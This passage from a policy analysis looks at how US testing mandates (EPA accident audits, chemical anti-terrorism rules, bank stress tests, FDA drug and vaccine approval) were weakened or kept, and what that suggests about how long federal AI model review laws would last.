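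The EPA's main argument against outside audits is that it has too little data to show that they work. It also admits that its own "inconsistency has caused regulatory uncertainty" and attributes this partly to the lack of data. But the reversals are one reason the data is lacking. The EPA first discussed outside audits in 1995, and 31 years later it still cannot compare accident rates before and after them, because neither rule lasted long enough to produce the data.

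Regulators can also read the same thin evidence in opposite ways. New Jersey has long had its own rules on safer technology. In 2019 the EPA concluded that accident rates in places with such programmes were no lower than the national rate, and gave this as a reason for repeal. Three years later, under President Biden, it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, at most two a year, to support any conclusion.

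One of the 2026 proposal's two audit options would address this problem. Plants with two accidents in five years would have to hire an outside auditor, and the EPA would collect the results for ten years. The duty would then expire unless the agency renewed it. Of 801 facilities that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years, so requiring an audit after one accident would send auditors to many plants that would not have a second. The drawback of waiting for two accidents is that nobody from outside would check a plant after its first.

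This option would also make the auditors less independent. It would drop a rule that bars them from taking a job with the audited company for two years, because the EPA fears it discourages scarce experts from doing audits. The company would also no longer have to send the findings to its board's audit committee. The September 2026 AI accord relies on both safeguards, and experts who can evaluate frontier models are probably scarce too.

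The EPA recorded 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, and it takes the decline as a sign that most plants already have good safety programmes. That may be right, but the 1996 rule applied throughout the period, so the decline does not show what plants would do without any duty. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases which injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years. Both figures can be correct because they count different events. Neither measures the effect of outside audits, because those had not started.

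### Five months without penalties for missed tests

On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it would not seek penalties for missed pollution monitoring, testing and reporting if it agreed that the Covid-19 pandemic was the cause. The policy ended on 31 August, a date the agency announced in late June, according to Brookings' *Don't ignore the links between poor air quality and public health*. Legal limits on pollution stayed in force. The closest equivalent for AI would be a government that kept its safety standards but stopped penalising developers for failing to provide test results.

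The most direct evidence would be a count of the smokestack tests and reports that companies missed, compared with earlier years. The count would still be hard to interpret, because a closed factory has no emissions to test and testing crews could not always travel. A fair comparison would include only plants that kept running.

The best-known study measured pollution instead. Persico and Johnson's *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of industrial sites that release toxic chemicals, to compare counties with many such sites to counties with few. After the announcement, pollution rose 11.8% more, on average, in the counties with many. In an early version, the dividing line was six sites.

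The comparison removes only those effects of the pandemic that were the same in both groups, such as an equal fall in traffic. Most states issued stay-at-home orders within a few weeks of the EPA's announcement, and counties with many factories have more people who cannot work from home. If roads and plants in those counties stayed busier, the study's estimate of the EPA policy's effect would include some of that difference.

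Persico and Johnson also estimate that the more industrial counties had 53% more Covid-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths as a result. These figures are less reliable than the pollution estimate. The first version put the increases at about 39% for cases and 19% for deaths, as E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* reported. The virus also spread at different speeds in different places for reasons unrelated to air quality. Andrew Wheeler, then the EPA's administrator, dismissed the research, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*, but he was defending his own agency's policy.

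The study has no data on whether any particular plant skipped a test or ran its filters less carefully, so the policy is a plausible but unproven cause of the extra pollution. If the effect is real, it was fast, since the first version of the study covered only late March to late May. A company can take less care without new investment, and an AI developer could likewise give its testers less time with the next model as soon as penalties stopped.

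The episode is less useful for predicting the effects of a permanent repeal, which would give companies a reason to dismiss testing staff or cancel long contracts with laboratories. They had little reason to do so under an emergency policy that they could expect to end.

### The lapse of the anti-terrorism programme

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered sites that held chemicals terrorists might steal or release. Companies had to report these chemicals to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with the AI testing centre CAISI). CISA classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk, and these had to follow security plans that met 18 standards. CISA approved the plans and inspected the sites, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* explains.

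The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023 because the Senate did not renew it in time. Opponents of a statute usually need the votes to repeal it, but when it has an expiry date, supporters need the votes to renew it and opponents only have to delay.

Government work stopped at once. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023), from a blog that follows the programme, lists what CISA could no longer do:

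- inspect high-risk sites, which it had been doing about 160 times a month
- check people with access to dangerous chemicals against a list of known and suspected terrorists, at a rate of about 9,000 names a month
- require physical or cyber security measures.

Companies also no longer had to report new stocks of dangerous chemicals. Four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired such chemicals, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. After six months, about 54,000 people had gained access without being checked against the list, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024).

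These totals are projections of how much checking the government stopped, and they don't measure whether companies became less careful. The 54,000, for example, is the earlier monthly rate multiplied by six. The vetting seldom found anyone, having identified more than 10 people with possible ties to terrorism over the programme's life, but a single missed case could be very serious.

Companies could keep their fences, guards and security plans without a legal duty, and many had already paid for them. They could not vet people against the terrorist watchlist on their own, because only the government could give them access to it. CISA warned that some sites might be storing more chemicals than their security could protect, but without inspections it could not find out how many. The absence of an attack would not show that security had held up either, because one database that the EPA cites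 contains no terrorist event at a North American processing plant since the 1970s.

Two industry groups, the American Chemistry Council and the National Association of Chemical Distributors, called on Congress to reinstate the programme quickly. Chemical Facility Security News (2023) attributes this support partly to CISA's willingness to work with companies and agree on measures that suited each site. The distributors' association was much less supportive of the EPA's accident rule, and in February 2025 it sued over the agency's refusal to reconsider the 2024 version.

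The association's different responses suggest that companies will defend a mandate if it gives them something they cannot get on their own. AI developers may have a similar reason to support government testing for dangers such as hacking or biological weapons, because some of those tests rely on classified information. They would have less reason to defend a review that only repeated their own tests.

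### Audits and safety work that continued

Plants still had to audit themselves throughout these changes, because the 1996 duty survived every reversal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, also kept a similar 1992 safety standard in force. The EPA says that some plants do not audit themselves adequately, but it proposes to drop or limit the outside audits that might reveal this.

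The EPA also still requires some outside audits through legal settlements with individual companies. It says these audits have brought clear benefits and plans to keep using them under either option. Repealing the general rule does not cancel settlements that companies have already signed. But new settlements depend on the EPA bringing cases, and an administration that dislikes the rule may bring fewer. Trade associations also run voluntary programmes in which outsiders verify their members' safety work. The EPA mentions these programmes but has no figures showing that they improve compliance.

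Companies also have financial reasons to prevent accidents. Accidents at the 662 plants cost about $2.8 billion over ten years. Less than 1% of that was damage to property outside the plants. Injuries and evacuations would add to the share borne by outsiders, but much of the measurable loss seems to fall on the companies' own sites. A company or its insurer would want to prevent that loss whatever the EPA required. Under the earlier model of private value in testing, this prevention work should largely survive a repeal.

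Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon depend more on a legal duty, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Developers could cut back on these tests without any visible effect until someone misused a model.

Such a reduction would be hard to detect if the records stopped too. The 2020 policy excused missed reports as well as missed tests, and the 2023 lapse ended the registration of dangerous chemicals along with the inspections. Congress could avoid this by putting AI developers' duty to report their tests in a law with no expiry date, separate from the one that gives the government power to block a model. If a later administration ended the review, developers would still have to disclose how much testing they did.

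## Bank stress tests: a testing duty relaxed by Congress

Congress can narrow a law even if it has no expiry date. Since 2010 federal law has required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to test whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Congress narrowed that duty in 2018 with votes from both parties. Silicon Valley Bank, which had never undergone the test, failed in 2023.

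### How a stress test works

The Fed describes a hypothetical recession using figures such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Its models then estimate what each bank would earn and lose over about two years. Losses reduce a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that must run out before depositors are at risk. The Fed reports each bank's remaining capital as a ratio to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

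In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the 32 banks it tested would lose nearly $708 billion. Because they would still earn income, their combined capital ratio would fall only from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

A bank that does badly in the test can stay open but must hold more capital. Since 2020 the Fed has used the test to set a "stress capital buffer" for each bank. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% and its planned dividends are worth half a percentage point, its buffer is 4%. It must then normally hold at least 8.5%, which is the 4.5% minimum plus the buffer. Below that level, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and executive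 bonuses. The very largest banks must hold a further surcharge.

### The 2018 law and the 2019 rules

The Fed ran the first stress test in early 2009, during the financial crisis. It tested 19 banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the tests permanent. It required the Fed to run annual tests on every bank with at least $50 billion in assets, and required every bank with more than $10 billion to run its own tests.

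In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion still had to take the Fed's test, but the law now required it only "periodically", and in 2019 the Fed chose to run it every two years. The table leaves out a few banks that face stricter treatment because of their foreign business or other risks.

| Bank's assets | Before the 2018 law | After the 2019 rules |
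|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion | Own test every year | No required test |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Fed test every year, own tests twice a year | No required test |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Fed test every year, own tests twice a year | Fed test every two years |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Fed test every year, own tests twice a year | Fed test every year, own test every two years |
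| Over $700 billion | Fed test every year, own tests twice a year | Fed test and own test every year |

The Senate passed the law by 67 votes to 31, clearing the 60-vote threshold with the support of 16 Democrats. A bill to abolish stress tests would probably have failed, but this one kept them for the best-known banks, and its supporters could present it as relief for smaller lenders. A later majority can loosen a statute in this way without defending a repeal.

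The statute still requires stress tests for banks in the $100 billion tier, and only Congress can end them, according to Reuters. The Fed can remove the capital planning, liquidity (having enough cash to meet withdrawals) and reporting requirements for those banks because it chose to add them.

### What banks did around the thresholds

The relaxation's effect on risk is hard to measure by comparing banks just above and just below a threshold. Banks choose how large to become, so those that stop just short of $100 billion may differ from those that grow past it. The 2019 rules also took effect shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, which brought new deposits to banks of every size. Spending on risk management is even harder to compare, because American banks do not report it separately in their regulatory accounts.

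Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets requires more compliance staff, risk systems and stress-testing capacity, at a cost of up to tens of millions of dollars a year. That figure comes from companies that want higher thresholds, but it suggests that the duty makes some banks do testing they would otherwise skip or do more cheaply.

Some banks also seem to have held back from growing. Reuters reported that banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets had announced only 33 takeovers of other banks in ten years, and its sources partly blamed the thresholds. Interest rates and competition policy also affect mergers, so the count does not show how many deals the rules prevented. If a review requirement were based on computing power, AI developers could similarly train models just below the limit.

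The Fed now plans to raise its own thresholds. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that the $700 billion tier might start at nearly $1 trillion, and that some requirements that now start at $100 billion might start at about $150 billion. The Fed has a fair reason, since a fixed dollar threshold covers more banks each year as prices rise and the economy grows. On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, testified that it was still developing a proposal, which would adjust the thresholds every five years (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)).

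### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups, whose deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

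SVB had passed $50 billion in assets shortly before the 2018 law, so under the original rules it would soon have faced annual tests. It grew past $100 billion during the pandemic, but the 2019 rules gave growing banks time to prepare, and SVB's first Fed test was not due until 2024.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure, which the Fed published that April (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but said its own supervisors had also underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. It also found that its response to the 2018 law, together with a softer approach to supervision, had impeded effective oversight (American Action Forum, *A mea culpa from the Fed*).

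The relaxation lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. Higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", according to a passage from the review quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), but they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Barr was judging his predecessor's policy. KQED noted that he took over in 2022 from Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes. The Fed's independent inspector general put more of the blame on supervisory staff. In the law firm Davis Polk's reading, the inspector general blamed the relaxed rules for weaker supervision only while SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. Bowman later commissioned another review, which also found that examiners were slow to act after identifying risks, according to 杨's article *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman* on the Chinese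 financial news site Wallstreetcn. The reviews agree that examiners were slow but disagree about how far the 2018 law and the 2019 rules were responsible.

Even an annual stress test might have missed SVB's main weakness, its exposure to rising interest rates. The Fed's main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed that rates would stay very low or fall, as they usually do in a recession. Bonds gain value when rates fall, so the test could have made a bank in SVB's position look safer than it was. For example, a bond portfolio whose value changes by 6% for each percentage-point change in rates would gain about 11% in the 2026 scenario, where the ten-year rate falls by 1.8 points. It would lose about 11% if the rate rose by the same amount.

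Even a stress test with rising rates might not have revealed SVB's whole problem, because banks of its size could leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital. The test also measures capital, whereas SVB collapsed because depositors demanded their money in a single day. Liquidity rules address that danger more directly, but the relaxation had weakened those too.

This reply is persuasive about the test but less so about the relaxation as a whole. The 2018 law and the 2019 rules reduced several kinds of scrutiny together, and an examiner preparing SVB for annual tests might have noticed the risk in its bonds even if the official scenario did not reveal it, though nobody can establish that now. The scenario problem is also a reason to worry about the June 2026 order on AI, which covers only hacking.

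Regulators promised to tighten the rules after the failure. A 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by 16% at the banks it covered, according to EconoTimes. A 2024 revision put the increase at 9% for the very largest banks. By December 2026 the Fed had still not finished the rules, though Bowman expected it to do so soon.

### Changes to the tests in 2025 and 2026

Banks had long complained that the Fed kept its models secret and that their capital requirements jumped from year to year. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the tests, and industry groups sued it the same month to get more influence over them. The Fed proposed changes in April and October 2025. It adopted them on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

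The Fed will now invite public comment each year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. If the bank in the earlier example had a buffer of 4% one year and a result of 3% the next, its buffer would fall to 3.5% instead of 3%. Averaging slows increases just as much, so a bank that suddenly became riskier would at first face only half the extra requirement. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, also on Wallstreetcn, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings without materially changing the overall level of capital.

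Barr, who remained on the Fed's board after giving up the supervision post, cast the only vote against. He had warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that publishing the models and scenarios would let banks game the test and turn it into an "ossified exercise". Banks had about two months to move out of the assets that the 2026 scenario would hit hardest, because the Fed published its proposed scenarios on 24 October 2025 and the test started from the banks' capital at the end of that year. There is no evidence that they did so.

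The banks also have a reasonable case. A test that sets a binding requirement affects how much they can lend and pay out, and they cannot plan for a result or challenge an error without seeing the model. AI developers face the same difficulty with the classified benchmarks of the June 2026 order. Publishing those benchmarks would make them easier to challenge, but would also make it easier to train a model to pass them. Banking Dive reported that Barr would rather stop using stress tests to set capital requirements, so that supervisors could keep changing the tests. But a test without automatic consequences depends heavily on the supervisors who use it, and the SVB reviews all found that supervisors were too slow.

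The new models may also make the test milder. The Fed calculated that its proposed changes would have raised banks' capital ratios under stress by an average of 0.29 percentage points in the previous two years, according to *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*, from the trade publication Risk.net. Some mid-sized banks would have done worse. The average increase is small compared with the 11.2% low point of the 2026 test, but it reduces the capital that banks must hold.

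In the meantime, the test had temporarily stopped determining banks' capital buffers, its main consequence. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 because it wanted to calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account (Federal Reserve (2026)). It still ran the 2026 test, and every bank stayed above the minimum. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that the Fed's decision froze the buffers at outdated levels.

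The annual test survives, but it covers fewer banks than it did in 2018. The Fed tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026, when mid-sized banks were also due for testing. Checking only whether the test still existed would have missed both the gaps in coverage and the suspended consequences. A model review law could weaken in the same way if officials raised the threshold for a frontier model or stopped acting on the results, even if evaluators kept publishing reports.

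### The guidance on checking banks' own models

Banks have also had to review their own models, such as those that score borrowers or detect money laundering. In 2011 the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how to do this, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Banks were to keep a list of their models and have people who had not built a model check its assumptions, data and results before the bank relied on it and regularly afterwards.

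The guidance was never binding, but large banks treated it as compulsory because examiners could criticise a bank that ignored it, and a bank that leaves such criticism unanswered risks formal penalties. This arrangement is closer to the internal checking teams in the September 2026 AI accord than to government review, because the bank did the work and the regulator checked whether it was adequate.

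The testing duty did not guarantee good modelling. According to the Fed's review of SVB, the bank changed its assumption in 2020 about how long customers would leave their deposits. Its model then showed less interest rate risk, although the bank had not reduced its actual risk.

The guidance lasted through three changes of president. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew it and issued a looser version, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 document on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies did not need a rulemaking to make these changes.

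The new guidance still advises banks to manage the risks of their models in proportion to their size and complexity, and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. The largest change is in enforcement. The FDIC stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026), which removes the pressure that had made the earlier guidance effective.

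The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Banks therefore get no advice from the guidance on how to check a frontier model, though other banking rules still apply. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

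Banks will probably keep much of their checking, because a faulty credit model loses them money. They have less reason to keep the checks they did mainly to satisfy examiners. Changes in the size of their model validation teams since April 2026 would show how much of the checking was done for examiners, but banks do not have to publish those staff numbers.

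## Medicines: a lasting system of approval and a recent break in vaccine policy

Drug approval is the closest American precedent for mandatory model review. A company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved it. Congress first required companies to submit new drugs for review in 1938 and made the requirement much stricter in 1962, and no administration since has removed it. The approval law has stayed the same since 2025, but federal vaccine policy has changed so sharply that Moderna, a leading vaccine maker, no longer plans to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials.

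### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within the time limit, normally 60 days and at most 180, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked, and almost nobody supervised tests on people, according to Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

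Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, showed how loose the supervision was. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she considered its testing inadequate. But more than 2.5 million tablets had already gone to doctors for "experimental" use. About 20,000 patients received them, and ten babies whose mothers took them were born with deformities. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

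The 1962 law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and it gave the FDA power over the trials. It also removed the agency's deadline. An administration that neglects the FDA therefore delays companies' products instead of freeing them from review.

Companies had to produce far more evidence. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to market a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

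### Company fees and the value of approval

By 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug. That year Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide. Fees covered 7% of the cost of drug review in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In fiscal year 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*.

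The FDA's power to charge these fees expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027. Congress has renewed it six times and has generally accepted the terms that the FDA negotiated with companies. The anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants ended because Congress missed a similar deadline, but there the companies' duties expired too. If the drug fees lapsed, companies would still need approval for new products, but the FDA would soon run short of money to review them. In September 2025 it had reserves for about 11.5 weeks.

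Companies therefore have a strong reason to lobby for renewal. The biotechnology trade association BIO helped negotiate the terms for 2028 to 2032 and has urged Congress to approve them on time (BIO, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but a senior FDA official did not expect the result to affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The health secretary must send Congress the final agreement by 15 January 2027.

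The law also discourages Congress from using the fees to replace taxpayers' money. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million, so it could have cut that spending by just over a quarter before losing access to the fees.

However, the fees did not protect the agency from staff cuts. The second Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Staff time on drug review rose slightly in the 2025 financial year, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, but that year began in October 2024, before the cuts. *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026) reports that the draft fee agreement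 for 2028 onwards refers to "high attrition" among FDA staff.

Critics also fear that relying on fees from companies could make FDA scientists less impartial. The benefits of the fees are hard to measure, too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the fees with cutting review times to a median of 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for urgent ones. But it compares these medians with an average from 1992, which a few very slow reviews could have raised.

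Approvals of generic drugs, cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired, slowed at first after companies started paying fees on them in 2012. By 2015, the median approval time had risen from 32 months to 42. Mulligan (2021) suggests in *Peltzman Revisited* that faster approval of new drugs had helped manufacturers, patients and the FDA, whereas faster approval of generics took income from companies already selling the drug. Leading AI developers might similarly give little support to a review that mainly helped new competitors reach the market.

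Approval also has commercial value. It provides a clear decision about a particular product, based on evidence the company assembled for that purpose. Doctors and patients can seldom judge a new drug themselves, and regulators in many smaller countries rely partly on FDA decisions. Even the best-known critic of the 1962 law, the economist Sam Peltzman, conceded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that official certification could in principle increase demand for new drugs. Private evaluators would struggle to provide the same service, because people could use their findings without paying, and buyers might distrust an evaluation the manufacturer had paid for. AI developers that hire their own auditors may face the same distrust.

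### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

Peltzman nevertheless argued that the law cost patients much more than it saved them. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test other explanations, Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. This implied that companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962 without the law. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

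Losing drugs that did not work would have done patients little harm. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs would have fallen as doctors found out that some were useless. Demand changed little over the first four years, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman valued the savings on ineffective drugs at roughly $100 million a year. He put patients' losses at $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer drugs and less information, plus another $50 million from weaker competition. He compared the net loss to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

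This method assumes that doctors can learn from experience which drugs work. Seidman doubts that they learn much without large controlled experiments. If they don't, steady sales before 1962 are poor evidence that the drugs were effective. Peltzman also compared his results with evaluations by the American Medical Association, which questioned the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 drugs it covered from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. The law may therefore have kept out some poor drugs, but Peltzman argued that waste still cancelled out about the same share of the drugs' benefits as before.

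The forecast is also uncertain because it is based on 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 shortly before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier decline, but with so little data, it could have missed another cause that continued after 1962. The article also leaves out safety, which was the main public concern after thalidomide. Peltzman estimated the law's effects on safety separately, in work that Seidman considers highly speculative.

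Presidents' annual economic reports cited Peltzman's work in 1975, 1987 and 1989, according to Mulligan, but Congress kept the requirement to prove that drugs work. Mulligan also describes a later study that found the 1992 reforms greatly benefited patients and drug companies with little loss of safety. This suggests that slow reviews caused some of the harm, and that the government could reduce that harm without dropping the requirement.

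The requirement could have survived even if Peltzman was right. Patients injured by a drug can blame the officials who approved it, but nobody knows which patients would have benefited from a drug that no company developed. Politicians therefore risk more by loosening the rules than by keeping them too strict. Established companies may also benefit if the cost of trials keeps competitors out.

### Vaccine policy in 2025 and 2026

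Vaccines need the same FDA approval as other medicines, but their makers also depend on the government to fund research and recommend their products. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, took charge of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in February 2025. The department includes the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recommends who should be vaccinated.

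Funding changed first. In May 2025 HHS cancelled an award to Moderna of roughly $590 million for late-stage work on a pandemic flu vaccine, BioWorld reported. The award also included a right to purchase doses. On 5 August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA is a molecule that carries instructions cells use to make proteins. Some of the projects were proposals from companies such as Pfizer and Sanofi that the government had not yet agreed to fund, so companies lost less than the total. HHS let a few final-stage contracts continue to "preserve prior taxpayer investment".

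Kennedy justified the cuts by saying that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" such as Covid-19 and flu. He wanted to fund vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate. That is a legitimate aim, and a government does not have to fund every promising technology. But the announcement gave no data to support his claim about mRNA vaccines. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist quoted in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*, called them "remarkably safe and effective".

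Officials also changed the advice that creates much of the demand for vaccines. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed and replaced every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The following month HHS adopted the committee's recommendation to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC ended its recommendation that all children get vaccines against Covid-19, flu, rotavirus, meningitis, hepatitis A and hepatitis B, according to Fierce Pharma's *Anti-vaccine sentiment pushes Moderna away from new late-stage infectious disease trials*.

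In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine. Mani Foroohar, a financial analyst, said in Fierce Biotech's *With the FDA's Moderna decision, vaccine makers face increasingly uncertain regulatory environment* that companies had designed their trials using the agency's earlier feedback and that the change felt like "a bait and switch". Companies rely on such feedback when they spend heavily, although it doesn't guarantee approval. If they cannot trust it, they may hesitate to start the next trial.

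The FDA later changed its mind. By June it was reviewing the vaccine, though its scientists pointed to shortcomings in the evidence (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). It approved the vaccine in August (Pecci, 2026, *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*). The approval undermines Kennedy's sweeping statement about mRNA vaccines, because the law requires evidence that a vaccine works. But Moderna may sell less than it had hoped, since Pecci expects public scepticism about mRNA to limit demand.

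### Moderna's late-stage trials

Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in January 2026 that the company did not foresee investing in new phase 3 vaccine trials, the large studies that normally come before approval. He argued that it could not earn a return without access to the American market, and blamed regulatory delays and the loss of government recommendations. He also said that opposition to vaccines would "100%" affect Moderna's ability to develop more of them.

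The statement came before the FDA's refusal, so the refusal cannot have caused it. The statement applied only to new trials. Moderna continued its phase 3 trial of a norovirus vaccine, but it had 12 other vaccine programmes in phase 2 or earlier that would eventually need large trials. The company would not say what would happen to those in phase 2.

Moderna's research spending fell 31% in 2025, from $4.5 billion to $3.1 billion, but most of that reduction should not be attributed to Kennedy. Moderna said this was partly because large respiratory vaccine trials were winding down, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg*. Demand had also collapsed after the pandemic, and Moderna's revenue fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024, before Kennedy took office, and then by another 42% in 2025. Bloomberg (2026) reported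 that the company had spent months looking for a partner to help pay for late-stage vaccine trials.

Cancer treatment had meanwhile become a more attractive investment. In January, Moderna and Merck reported that adding their experimental cancer vaccine to an existing drug cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49% over five years. Moderna's shares later rose 177% after further success with the vaccine (Altus, 2026, *Moderna CEO warns China is investing heavily in mRNA*). A company short of cash might have moved money from infectious diseases to cancer under any health secretary. But in October 2025, Moderna's head of cancer research had cited both the political climate and medical need as reasons for the shift.

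Policy probably affected decisions about future trials more than spending in 2025. Suppose a trial costs 100 and has a 60% chance of leading to approval. An approved vaccine earns 300 if the government recommends it and 120 if it does not. On average, the trial earns 180 with a recommendation and 72 without one, so the company would expect to profit only if it thought the chance of a recommendation was above 26%. Officials can therefore make a trial unprofitable by making a recommendation less likely, even if the approval standard and the trial's chance of success stay the same.

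Moderna has responded partly by relying more on other countries. It expected half of its 2026 sales to come from outside the United States, up from 38% in 2025. Regulators in Britain and Australia were already reviewing its flu vaccine when the FDA refused to review it. But Moderna is a single company that depends heavily on mRNA, so its decisions are a poor guide to what larger drug companies with more varied products will do.

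### Supports that AI developers lack

The vaccine changes did not weaken the legal standard for approval. Companies still had to run trials to sell a new vaccine, but officials made those trials less worthwhile through decisions the approval law leaves to them. A model review statute would also leave some decisions to officials. It could require developers to submit test results, but a new administration might still change which tests it accepted after developers had paid for them. AI developers are less exposed to such decisions in one respect, because most customers do not wait for a government recommendation before using a model.

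AI review lacks most of the other supports of drug approval. No federal statute requires developers to prove that a model is safe, and developers pay no fees to fund government evaluators. Drug companies and the FDA agree on a method, the controlled clinical trial, while AI evaluators still disagree about which results would show that a model is safe enough to release. A drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days, so it is harder to say exactly what the government has approved.

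Official approval is also worth less to an AI developer, for now, than to a drug company. Without FDA approval, a drug company could not legally sell its product, and few doctors would want to prescribe it. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models that no government has certified. Until hospitals, banks or foreign regulators ask for a certificate, developers will see review mainly as a cost and a delay.

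## The AI bills of 2026 and what would make them last

No federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for review, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals for such a law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Drug approval gained supporters over decades, but a model review law would face its first change of president in January 2029, possibly within weeks of taking effect.

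### From the June draft to the December bills

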